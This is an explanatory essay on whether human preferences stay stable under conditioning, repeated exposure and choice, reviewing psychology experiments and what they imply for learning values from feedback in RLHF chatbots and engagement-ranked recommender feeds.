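# How stable human preferences are under conditioning and influence, and what this means for learning values from feedback

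## What learning values from feedback assumes about preferences

Learning values from feedback means building an AI system that infers what people want from how they respond to it, such as which of two answers they pick, which video they click, or how long they keep watching. Companies use it to train chatbots and to run the recommender systems that choose what appears in an online feed. It matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human wishes and values, because these are so hard to write down as explicit rules. The practice works only if human preferences are reasonably stable. Psychology experiments give some reason to doubt that they are, since pairing a thing with something pleasant, or simply showing it repeatedly, can change how much people like it.

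Suppose a woman opens a video app and, in her first month, clicks on one in twenty of the woodworking videos it offers. The app keeps offering them, and six months later she clicks on one in five. She may have liked woodworking from the start, and the app has become better at finding videos that suit her. She may have bought a house and need shelves. Or six months of woodworking videos may have given her a taste for them. The click log could look the same in all three cases. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that when an algorithm keeps learning from its users, it becomes hard to know whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. To distinguish these, the company would need to know what she would have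 clicked on if the app had never pushed woodworking videos, and her log does not contain that.

### Preferences, values and feedback

A preference is a person's disposition to favour one option over another. A choice is an act, and a person can choose against her preference by mistake, from habit, or because the thing she wanted was not offered. Economists have often treated whatever a person chooses as what she prefers, an approach they call revealed preference. An attitude, in the psychologist's sense, is how favourably a person regards a single thing, without comparing it to anything else. Many experiments on conditioning and exposure measure attitudes, usually as ratings of liking, so what people would choose has to be inferred from the results.

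Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers use "preference" for at least three things: a disposition to choose, a feeling of liking, and a considered judgement that one option is better. They call the concept thin because a ranking of two options leaves out the reasons for the ranking.

A value is a lasting, general standard by which a person judges options and can also judge her own preferences. In an example from Ashton and Franklin, a fast-food restaurant across the road may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her standing wish to be healthy. Someone may also enjoy a film and wish that she did not. In cases like these, a system that satisfies the preference works against the value, but it will look successful by any measure that counts only what people eat or watch.

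Alignment researchers do not always distinguish values from preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The word "value" also has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. There it means a numerical estimate of future reward, unrelated to anyone's principles.

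Feedback is any human response that developers use to train or steer a system, such as comparisons, ratings, clicks, watch time, and thumbs up or down. The woman's click is feedback, and it gives some evidence that she preferred that video to the others on her screen, but much weaker evidence about what she values.

### How a chatbot learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tasks that have no answer key. A developer can check a sum or run code. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives a contrasting example in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. He asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and somebody has to judge which poem is better because no test can determine it.

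In RLHF, annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer then trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, so that its scores predict the annotators' choices. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also collect ratings of single answers or a thumbs up or down, but Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* says that in practice almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings, reduced to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. These labels don't record whether the annotator thought the chosen answer was slightly better or far better.

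The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score that the reward model gives to answer A. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the formula gives A a 0.73 probability of winning, or about 73 wins in 100 comparisons. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores does not change the probability. To fit the reward model, the developer starts with the picks and adjusts the scores to make those picks as probable as possible under the formula. If A won 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or roughly 1.

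That step discards a good deal of information. A difference of about 1 could come from 73 people who firmly prefer A and 27 who firmly prefer B, from 100 people who all waver and would each pick A nearly three times in four, or from 46 people who firmly prefer A and 54 who have no view and toss a coin. The standard formula has a term for each answer but none for who judged it, when, or whether they cared.

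### How a feed ranks by engagement

A recommender system learns mostly from what people do, without annotators. X (formerly Twitter) has published large parts of its recommender code, so outsiders know more about its feed than about most. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how the 2025 version fills a user's main feed. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user does and doesn't follow. Machine-learning models then predict the user's engagement with each post, meaning measured use such as likes, replies or time spent. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last stage mixes the ranked posts with advertisements.

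The ranking turns several predictions into one score. In a later release, PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports, the model predicts fifteen kinds of response for each post, from likes, replies and time spent viewing to blocks, mutes and reports. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of these probabilities:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

The weights can change which post ranks first. According to a report on the 2023 release cited by Bekavac and Mayer, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, or 150 times as much if the author of the post then engaged with the reply. For example, a user might have a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, but a 4% chance of liking a provocative political post and a 2% chance of replying to it. If a like is worth 1 and a reply 27, the photograph scores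 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 and the political post 0.04 + 0.54 = 0.58. The political post ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. The published code does not include the production weights, so people outside the company don't know which ones X uses today.

The recommender uses the user's response to what she sees as data for later predictions. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) draws attention to the loop this creates. Recommenders target behaviour, but behaviour shapes preferences as well as expressing them, so influencing what a user does can also change what she prefers.

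A common model represents a user as a list of numbers, one for each attribute a video might have, and each video as a matching list. It predicts her response by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In the ordinary version, her true list stays fixed and the system's estimate of it improves. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) studies a version in which her true list moves towards a recommended item if she already likes it and away from it if she does not. Both versions predict more clicks on the woodworking videos, the ordinary one because the system's estimate approaches her fixed taste, and the other because her mild taste grows with each video.

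### The static-preference assumption

RLHF and engagement ranking both treat a person's response as a measurement of a preference that already exists. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call this the static-preference assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, and argue that existing alignment methods depend on it. The assumption comes partly from the mathematics that reinforcement learning took from control engineering, in which a reward function returns the same number whenever the same action occurs in the same situation. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe how developers applied that mathematics to human preferences, which change over time. Personalisation does not remove the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that an assistant that adapts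 to each user may still take the preferences it currently infers as its target.

The assumption contains three claims: the person holds the preference before anyone asks (*existence*), the preference lasts (*stability*), and the system learning from the person does not change it (*independence*). Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

Learning values from feedback assumes that annotators have preferences about the items they rate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotators sometimes have to rate a routine greeting about which they have no reason to feel anything. An annotator might enter 70 out of 100 for every such item. Her ratings would be perfectly steady and uninfluenced by any system, but they would not reflect any preference. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. A milder case is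 the constructed preference, which a person forms at the moment of being asked.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found that people's stated preferences were unstable even without a learning system influencing them. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the scenarios twice in every session, over three to five sessions spread across up to two weeks. The 404 people analysed changed their response to the same scenario between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some of this must be inattention. But the researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and found that models from sessions further apart agreed less. Inattention alone, at a constant rate, would not produce that pattern, so how some people decided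 probably did change.

Independence is the hardest of the three to isolate in real data. Carroll and colleagues isolate it with an invented case, in which Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows them to him anyway, he comes to want more of them, but he goes back to not wanting them if it leaves him alone. Bob has a definite preference at every moment, and his original one would have lasted indefinitely if the system had done nothing.

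How exposed a method is to this last failure depends on whether the people who supply the feedback are also the people the system goes on to affect. A contract annotator compares some of a chatbot's answers, but the chatbot's later behaviour affects other people. The woman with the video app supplies the clicks and also receives the videos. Chatbots that learn from their own users' approval are like the video app, so they directly face the worry in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that, if preferences form during the interaction, the system helps produce the signal it is supposed to satisfy.

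### The argument from malleable preferences

These pieces combine into an argument against taking feedback at face value:

1. Conditioning and repeated exposure can shift people's preferences, often without their noticing.
2. Methods that learn from feedback treat people's responses as a fixed signal of what they prefer.
3. A system optimised on such responses gains by shifting them.

Therefore, the success of such a system, as its own feedback measures it, does not show that it serves the person's values.

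The conclusion is only about evidence. The woman with the woodworking videos may be delighted with her new hobby, and it may fit her values very well, but her clicks cannot establish this. A claim that the app has harmed her would require more than these three premises, including an account of which preference changes are bad.

Premise 1 is weakest in how widely it applies. The preferences that shift in a laboratory may be ones that people hardly care about, and *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) responds to the objection that preferences are unstable by arguing that some are relatively stable. Premise 2 may describe what is convenient for developers more than what they believe, since a developer who refits a model to new responses every week can track changing preferences without assuming that they are fixed. Premise 3 holds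 only if the system can find actions that shift people's preferences and its training rewards those actions. A ranker that optimizes only for the next click may never meet those conditions.

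## Preferences created by conditioning

Conditioning is learning from events that happen together. In the textbook case, a dog that always hears a bell before it eats comes to salivate at the sound. The dog can learn to expect food without coming to like the bell. Psychologists have studied whether people come to like something because of what appeared beside it.

### Patterns that came with food

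In *Conditioned Preference in Humans*, Johnsrude, Owen and colleagues (1999) tried to create preferences among three abstract patterns that were neutral at the start. Twenty students completed 180 trials of what looked like a counting task, in which the patterns appeared repeatedly. One pattern came with a food reward on 90% of its appearances, another on 50% and the third on 10%. The counting held the students' attention and disguised the purpose of the experiment.

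Afterwards the students had to choose between patterns, and they favoured the 90% pattern over the 10% pattern (F(1,95) = 14.0, p = .0003). If the food had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3 times in 10,000. When the researchers asked the students to explain their choices, all 20 said they chose based on how the pattern looked.

The result is less impressive when the conditioned patterns are compared with ones the students had never seen. Students did not reliably prefer the 90% pattern to these novel patterns (p = .10), but they did prefer the novel patterns to the 10% pattern, which had usually come without food (p = .005). The clearer effect was therefore aversion. With only 20 students, these p-values don't establish that the aversion was stronger than any attraction. However, people also tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, which would tend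 to favour both conditioned patterns over the novel ones. Despite this familiarity, students showed no clear preference for the 90% pattern, even though it had usually come with food, and they liked the 10% pattern less than the novel ones.

The students' explanations are good evidence that they did not know why they preferred certain patterns, but much weaker evidence that they had not noticed which patterns came with food. A student who says she likes a pattern's shape seems to be reporting her own taste, and she leaves out a cause that the experimenter introduced. She may know which pattern came with snacks and still believe that she picks it for its shape.

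### Evaluative conditioning

Most research on conditioned liking uses pictures, words or sounds instead of food. Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much someone likes a thing, caused by pairing it with something they already like or dislike. In a typical experiment, a psychologist shows people an unfamiliar soft-drink brand together with a pleasant photograph several times, then asks them to rate the brand. Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) explain that the brand must appear alone during the rating to show that people's feelings about the brand itself have changed, since a rating given with the photograph still on the screen might reflect only the photograph.

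Levey and Martin (1975) ran an early version with ten adults and 50 unfamiliar postcards of paintings and scenery. Each person first sorted the postcards into liked, neutral and disliked, so that the experiment could use their own tastes. The researchers wanted to know whether people could come to like a neutral picture without a stimulus as physically arousing as food or an electric shock.

Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, combined 214 studies and found a mean effect of d = 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.58), which psychologists usually call moderate. Here, d is the difference between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen rating of an item paired with something pleasant would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a comparison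 item about 64% of the time, compared with 50% without conditioning.

Results varied widely around this average, and Hofmann and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the variance between studies came from real differences among them rather than sampling error. They found larger effects when participants knew which items had gone together and when the pleasant or unpleasant item stayed on screen long enough to see. Walther and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which the effect grew with the number of pairings but levelled off after 20. This gives some reason to doubt that liking would keep increasing if someone saw the same pairing hundreds of times.

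Psychologists disagree about why pairing works. According to one account, the good feeling that the photograph produces is automatically linked to the brand in memory, whether or not the person notices or approves. Theorists who accept this usually think that people can also form likes by deliberate reasoning, so the position is called dual-process theory. The rival account, propositional theory, proposes only one process, in which a person notices that the brand goes with pleasant things, forms a belief about what that means, and treats the belief as a reason to like the brand.

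The two accounts predict different reactions when a pairing's meaning conflicts with the feeling it evokes. Suppose a viewer repeatedly sees a man's face beside photographs of burning houses, then learns that he is a firefighter. Automatic association would tend to make her dislike him, because his face appeared with something unpleasant, while inference would tend to make her like him. The difference also matters for advertising. If conditioning works through inference, viewers can protect themselves by deciding that a celebrity's smile is no reason to buy perfume, but that decision may not help if conditioning works automatically.

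Both processes may exist. De Houwer (2007), in *A Conceptual and Theoretical Analysis of Evaluative Conditioning*, argues that what conditioning requires depends on which process produces it in a given case, and that this could explain why studies of these requirements conflict so often. He recommends asking when a condition such as awareness is necessary, rather than whether it is necessary in general.

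Pairing can change how healthy, athletic or trustworthy something seems, as well as how much people like it, as in the experiments Uram and Balas (2026) describe in *Shaping attitudes toward body-related cues via evaluative conditioning*. Such results fit the inferential account, because repeatedly seeing a brand beside athletes gives the viewer a reason, though a poor one, to believe the two are connected. They also mean that conditioning can give people a reason for the preference it creates. Someone may sincerely say that she chose a drink because it seemed healthy.

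### Whether people have to notice the pairing

Dual-process theory predicts that conditioning can happen without awareness of the pairing, and propositional theory predicts that it can't. The most direct test is to stop people from noticing the pairing. Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017), in *Subliminal influence on preferences?*, paired images with pleasant or unpleasant sounds and varied how long the images stayed on the screen. In two experiments, the sounds changed how much people liked the images when the images appeared for a full second, but not when they appeared too briefly to be seen consciously.

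Other experimenters have distracted participants with a second task during the pairings. Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2023) review this work in *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects* and conclude that conditioning is unlikely when people fail to take in which items go together. However, distraction and very brief display are imperfect tests, because they may weaken any automatic process along with awareness.

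The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the surveillance task, a gentler method that the psychologists Michael Olson and Russell Fazio introduced in 2001. Participants watch a stream of images and respond whenever a particular target appears. The other images include cartoon characters, some shown with pleasant words and pictures and others with unpleasant ones. Olson and Fazio reported that these pairings changed people's attitudes to the characters, even among participants who seemed not to have noticed the pairings.

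Most later studies with the task were small, so Moran and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, organised a replication across several laboratories, with 1,478 adults and a preregistered analysis plan. The original finding replicated, with a small conditioning effect remaining when they excluded "aware" participants by Olson and Fazio's rule. They found no effect when they used three other rules for deciding who had been aware, and they advise caution in using the task to support claims about unaware conditioning. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), who reanalysed the same data in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*, also regard the replication's evidence as weak.

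The findings therefore depend a good deal on how researchers decide that someone was unaware of the pairings. A loose rule counts some people who half noticed as unaware, and a handful of them could produce a small average effect. Classifying each participant as aware or unaware is also crude, because someone might remember what one character was paired with but not another. Many researchers now test memory item by item. Stahl and colleagues report that these studies have generally found no conditioning for items whose pairing the person misremembers.

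Item-by-item tests can overstate how much participants remember. Suppose a participant has forgotten the photograph that was paired with a brand but finds that she likes the brand. If asked whether the photograph was pleasant, she may infer from her liking that it was, and answer yes. The researcher will then record her as remembering and miss a real case of conditioning without memory.

An alternative method, process dissociation, estimates the role of memory by setting it against attitude. One group says whether an item's partner was pleasant or unpleasant, and gives its own feeling about the item when it can't remember. Another group gives the opposite of what it remembers, but still gives its own feeling when it can't remember. Let m be the share of pairings that people remember, and c the share of forgotten items for which their feeling matches the pairing. In simplified form, the proportion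 of answers that match the pairing is:

first group = m + (1 − m) × c

second group = (1 − m) × c

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves m. If 82% of answers match in the first group and 22% in the second, m is 0.60. Then c is 0.22 / 0.40 = 0.55, slightly above the 0.50 expected if forgotten pairings had no influence. These numbers are invented, but studies using the method have found a small effect like this.

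Participants who say they don't remember a pairing may have a vague memory that they are too cautious to claim, and that memory will then look like an unconscious attitude. Stahl and colleagues point to an experiment in which the estimates changed when researchers changed how sure people had to be before reporting a memory. Their own method gives participants two separate sets of "pleasant" and "unpleasant" buttons, one for reporting a remembered pairing and the other for reporting a feeling when they do not remember, so researchers can see which kind of answer a person thinks she is giving for each item. Across three experiments, the results did not support the idea that conditioning occurs without a feeling of remembering.

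The evidence now suggests that conditioning doesn't work unless people are aware of the pairing, although it can't exclude very small effects. People's preferences could still shift without their noticing, because someone who is aware of the pairing may not realize that it influenced her. For example, a viewer can remember that an actor she likes appeared in a perfume advertisement, be influenced by it, and sincerely believe that she prefers the perfume for its smell. None of these memory tests measures whether people know what caused their liking, which is what the students in the 1999 experiment got wrong.

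However, the link with awareness strengthens a simpler objection, that participants are merely complying with the experimenter. Someone who has seen a soft drink paired with a dozen pleasant photographs can guess what the psychologist expects and raise her rating of the drink to be helpful, even though her preference has not changed. Only people who noticed the pairing could do this, so compliance would also make conditioning appear to depend on awareness.

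Researchers try to rule this out with indirect measures such as the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort an item together with good or bad words. Participants who want to please the experimenter have less control over their speed than over their ratings. Hofmann and colleagues found that conditioning was weaker on implicit measures than on self-report. Compliance could explain some of the difference, and so could noise in the reaction times.

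*Learning to Dislike Chocolate* shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. The experiment paired images of chocolate with unpleasant pictures. Among the 52 people who went through the pairings, those who better remembered that the pictures were unpleasant also stated less favourable attitudes to chocolate (r = −0.37, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). Memory for the pairing was not related to any outcome other than these stated attitudes, which fits compliance rather well. But people who had come to dislike chocolate may have inferred the answer in the memory test from their dislike, and with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a modest relation to the other outcomes.

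### Undoing a conditioned preference

After pairing a brand with pleasant photographs, psychologists can show the brand several more times by itself, a procedure called extinction. The dog in the textbook case would stop salivating, but people often go on liking the brand. The meta-analysis found that conditioned liking was smaller after extinction, though Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues (2020) note in *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* that what remains is still substantial. Many single studies have found little or no change. This suggests that conditioned liking is more than an expectation that something pleasant is about to happen, since such an expectation should fade when the pleasant thing stops coming. Liking seems to depend on how often two things have occurred together, and seeing one of them alone afterwards does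 not reduce it much.

Counterconditioning is more forceful because the experimenter now pairs the brand with something unpleasant. It tends to reverse likes that come from simple pairing: people rate the brand favourably after the first round and unfavourably after the second.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether the same holds for likes that people acquire through their own actions, in seven preregistered studies with 1,071 participants in total. In the learning phase, a picture of appetising food appeared on the screen, and pressing the correct key replaced it with an invented brand name, such as Morag. On other trials a Chinese character appeared, and pressing a different key brought up the same brand name. The same procedure linked a second brand and a second character to unappetising food. In earlier experiments of this kind, people had come to like both the brand that followed appetising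 food and the character that led to that brand, although the character and the food never appeared together.

The researchers then tried extinction in four of the studies. They stopped showing the brand after the food, the character, or both, and in the fourth study they presented the character by itself. They used ratings, the Implicit Association Test and a measure of what people intended to do to compare people who went through this phase with people who had only done the learning phase. The new likes were hard to extinguish consistently.

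The remaining three studies tried counterconditioning. Replacing the appetising food with unappetising food, and the reverse, worked in one of them. The researchers then tried to reverse people's likes by rearranging which items led to which brand. From all seven studies, they conclude that the likes and dislikes were generally resistant to both extinction and counterconditioning. The first four studies lasted about half an hour each, so preferences that survived extinction there had outlasted only a few minutes of contrary experience. The items were also invented brands and characters chosen to be neutral, and people have little reason to revise an opinion about something they will never meet again.

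Hornstein, Lazar and Eisenberger (2024), in *Loneliness and the persistence of fear*, tested preferences after a longer delay. They paired pictures of everyday objects such as pens and pillows with pictures of baby animals, dangerous animals or more everyday objects, seven times each. Participants rated the objects, then saw each one alone three times, a procedure called extinction. Two weeks later, 782 of them rated the objects again. Dislikes created by pairing with snakes, spiders and sharks faded less in people who scored high on a loneliness questionnaire, while likes created by pairing with kittens and puppies showed no such difference. Because every participant went through extinction, the study can't separate its effect from ordinary forgetting. The results do suggest that conditioned preferences last longer in some people than in others, and that this variation may differ between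 likes and dislikes.

If a feed has made someone like a product by showing it alongside things she enjoys, showing the product without them (extinction) may leave most of the liking in place. Reversing this unwanted influence might take counterconditioning, such as deliberately pairing the product with things she dislikes, which is itself an attempt to change what she likes.

### Choices shifted by a tone and a button press

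All of these experiments used something pleasant or unpleasant to change preferences. Schonberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2014) showed in *Changing value through cued approach* that people's choices can shift without it. Hungry participants first bid for snacks in an auction, which measured how much each snack was worth to each person. During training, they saw pictures of the snacks one at a time, for about a second each, and the pictures were repeated many times. For some snacks, always the same ones, a tone sounded just before the picture vanished, and participants had to press a button before it was gone. The other snacks had no tone and required no button press. Participants received no food or money for pressing.

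Participants then chose between pairs of snacks for which they had bid similar amounts, only one of which had come with the tone. Among snacks they already valued highly, they picked the one that had come with the tone roughly 60 to 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if training had no effect. The effect was weaker among snacks they valued little. After the longest training, it lasted at least two months.

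Salomon, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2018) extended the method in *The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism for Long-Term Non-Reinforced Behavioral Change*. Across ten samples with 255 participants in all, they shifted choices among faces, abstract images and emotional pictures as well as snacks. Visual cues worked, and so did unpleasant ones. The shift was still present in follow-up sessions one to six months later. Training did not make items more attractive if people found them negative to begin with.

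Compliance is a less convincing explanation here than for ratings. Participants were choosing between foods they might actually eat, a tone gives no obvious hint that one snack is better than another, and few people would keep choosing snacks to please an experimenter for months. Schonberg and colleagues favour an explanation based on attention. Eye-tracking showed that participants looked more at the cued snacks while choosing, and brain scans showed stronger activity for those snacks in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead whose activity tends to rise with how much a person values an option.

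The participants' tendency to choose the cued snacks counts as a preference even if those snacks only catch the eye more easily and aren't enjoyed more, because a preference requires only a disposition, and a tendency that lasts for months is one. Anyone who learned about these participants only from their choices would conclude that they preferred the cued snacks, and that conclusion would be correct for predicting their next choice.

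### How far the shifts reach

These experiments show that small to moderate shifts in preference are fairly easy to produce, mostly for things that are new to people or options they already value about equally. The restriction to near ties matters a great deal because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, the same change in scores affects choices less when one option is strongly preferred. Suppose training moves someone from choosing a snack 50% of the time to choosing it 62% of the time. This is a change of about 0.5 in the difference between the two snacks' scores. If she picks her favourite over another snack 90% of the time, and training on the other snack changes the difference by the same amount, she will still pick her favourite about 85% of the time. An observer would call the first change a new preference but might not notice the second.

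Even this calculation assumes that conditioning moves a strong preference as far as a weak one, and experiments on invented brands and matched snacks can't test this. Uram and Balas report that the more rigorous studies have mostly failed to condition things people care about deeply, such as how they feel about their own bodies.

But near ties and new items are common in the data that AI systems learn from. An annotator often compares two competent answers that differ only in tone, and a feed mostly offers users videos they haven't seen before. In such cases, a shift of ten or fifteen percentage points can change which option is chosen more often.

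## Preferences changed by exposure and by a person's own choices

In conditioning experiments, psychologists pair an item with something else, such as a pleasant photograph or a tone. People can also come to like an item more just by encountering it again, or because they once chose it.

### Repeated exposure

Mere exposure is a change in liking that comes from repeated exposure alone. The psychologist Robert Zajonc tested it in 1968 with nonsense words, Chinese characters and photographs of faces. In the test with characters, he showed people who knew no Chinese some characters more often than others, up to 25 times. He then told them the characters stood for adjectives and asked them to guess how favourable each meaning was. They guessed more favourable meanings for the characters they had seen more often. These guesses measure liking only indirectly, but experiments that asked people how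 much they liked items, or had them choose between items, found the same pattern.

In a 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments, Robert Bornstein found an average correlation of r = 0.26 between exposure and liking. If half the items in an experiment are familiar and half are new, this corresponds to a d of about 0.54, nearly the same as the 0.52 for evaluative conditioning. The effect was stronger for unfamiliar things shown briefly, and weaker for children and for paintings and drawings. It tended to be larger when people waited before rating the items, so it is probably more than a brief reaction to having just seen them.

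In Bornstein's data, liking usually peaked after 10 to 20 exposures, and a 2017 meta-analysis by Matthew Montoya and colleagues also found that liking rises and then falls with repetition. The turning point depends on the material. *Headlines win elections*, a study of fictitious news coverage of politicians, reports that about 10 presentations reliably produce the effect, but that for some kinds of item it reverses at 30 or more. The study used 40 presentations as a deliberately hard test and still found an effect on voting behaviour. In *Listen, Learn, Like!*, 21 people preferred melodies they had heard 32 times to melodies they had never heard, with no sign yet of boredom. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the result (p = .032) was close to the usual .05 threshold.

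The usual explanation for why repeated exposure increases liking is fluency, the ease with which the mind processes something. People take in a picture more easily the second time, and they mistake the pleasant feeling of ease for liking the picture. *When twice is better than once* found that liking rose for items repeated after several others, but not for items shown twice in a row, possibly because people expect an immediate repeat to feel easy and so do not interpret the ease as liking. Fluency alone would not make liking fall again, so psychologists usually add boredom as a separate process that builds up more slowly.

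Zajonc thought that exposure could increase liking without awareness, because people in some experiments preferred shapes that had been shown too briefly for them to recognise. *Exposure Is Not Enough* casts doubt on this. Repetition made faces more pleasant when people could see them (d = 0.86), but not when the experimenters kept the faces out of their awareness (d = 0.06). As with conditioning, people may need to notice the thing itself, even if they never realise that repetition made them like it.

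The effect of exposure also depends on how much people liked a thing at the start. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015), participants smelled the same odours in several sessions. All the odours became more familiar, but only the neutral and mildly pleasant ones came to smell more pleasant. Ratings of the very pleasant odours may have had little room to rise, but that would not explain why ratings of the unpleasant ones did not improve.

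### Brands that people take with them

Outside the laboratory, familiarity and liking are closely related. *BRAND*, a database of people's ratings of well-known brands, reports a correlation of 0.73 between the two. This is much larger than the experimental effect, probably because people buy brands they like and so become familiar with them, and because good products become well known. To find out whether past experience creates a preference, researchers need to compare people who had different experiences in the past but now live in the same circumstances.

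In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) studied Americans who had moved between states. Market shares for brands of packaged groceries vary widely across the country. A family that moves to another state finds the same shops, prices and advertising as its new neighbours, so if it keeps buying differently from them, the difference must come from something it brought with it.

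When people moved to a new state, about 60% of the gap between the old state's buying habits and the new state's closed immediately. The rest closed slowly, with half of it taking more than 20 years. Suppose a coffee brand accounts for 60% of coffee purchases in a woman's old state and 40% in her new one. On these figures, the brand's share of her purchases would fall from 60% to about 48% at once and would still be above 44% two decades later. Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute 40% of the geographic variation in market shares to preferences that people formed through past exposure.

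People who live in a place see its brands, but they also drink the coffee, learn habits from their parents and watch years of local advertising. The migration data cannot separate these influences, so they are better evidence for the effect of experience in general than for the effect of exposure alone. The data also show that a preference can arise by chance and still be very stable. If the woman had grown up elsewhere, she would prefer a different coffee, yet yearly tests would find her tastes almost fixed. The immediate change in her purchases was mostly a response to what the new shops offered, so an economist who inferred her preferences directly from her purchases would wrongly conclude that most of her change in taste happened in the week she moved.

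### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate a set of household appliances, then offered each woman a choice between two of them as a gift. When the women rated the appliances again, the one they had chosen tended to go up and the one they had rejected tended to go down. Psychologists call this widening gap spreading, and they measure it as

spread = (change in rating of chosen item) − (change in rating of rejected item)

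Brehm's method became known as the free-choice paradigm, and dozens of later experiments with it found the same result. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. A woman who has chosen the toaster is uneasy about the good points of the coffee maker she gave up, so she eases the discomfort by thinking less of the coffee maker. A rival explanation, self-perception theory, does not require discomfort. The woman sees that she picked the toaster and infers that she must like it.

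Either way, the choice would have changed her preference. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out a much more ordinary possibility that researchers had overlooked for half a century.

### How fixed preferences can seem to shift

Ratings are noisy. A person who rates the same 50 albums twice in an afternoon will give some of them different scores without having changed her mind. She may therefore give two albums the same rating without liking them equally, and her choice between them is some evidence of which one she already preferred.

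Suppose 100 women each rate a toaster and a coffee maker at 7 out of 10, and their preferences never change. Sixty truly like both at 7. Twenty like the toaster at 8 and the coffee maker at 6, but rated the toaster a point too low and the coffee maker a point too high. The other twenty have the opposite preference and made the opposite errors. Women who prefer one item choose it 80% of the time. When the women rate both items again, their errors cancel out on average, so the ratings match their true liking.

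- The 60 women without a preference show an average spread of 0, whichever appliance they pick.
- Of the 40 with a preference, 32 choose the appliance they like better. Its rating goes from 7 to 8 and the other's from 7 to 6, a spread of +2.
- The remaining 8 choose the appliance they like less and show a spread of −2.

The average is (32 × 2 − 8 × 2) / 100 = 0.48 points. Brehm's method would count this as a change in preference, although nobody's preference has changed. The false result comes from sorting the appliances by the women's choices. If the researcher had measured how much toasters gained on coffee makers, the twenty women who favour toasters would have cancelled out the twenty who favour coffee makers, and the result would have been zero.

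Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, found the same thing when they simulated the experiment 10,000 times with fixed preferences. In their simulation, the artefact also produced more spreading after hard choices than after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, so comparing hard and easy choices, which researchers had often done as a safeguard, does not rule out the artefact. The artefact is smaller after easy choices because a researcher learns almost nothing new about a person's preferences from her choice between something she rated 9 and something she rated 3.

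Chen and Risen tried to prove that the method always finds positive spreading when preferences are fixed, provided that ratings are unbiased but noisy and that people tend to choose what they prefer. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved this for items with equal first ratings, as in the example above, but showed that it is false in general. When the first ratings differ, the bias can be negative. Suppose someone truly likes one picture a point more than another, but by chance first rates it two points higher. Her next ratings will be one point apart on average, so if she chooses the picture she rated higher, the measured spread will average −1. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the method is flawed, but argue that if noise alone explained the results, experiments with unequal ratings should often have found negative spreading. Decades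 of positive results therefore suggest a real effect, unless the negative results stayed unpublished.

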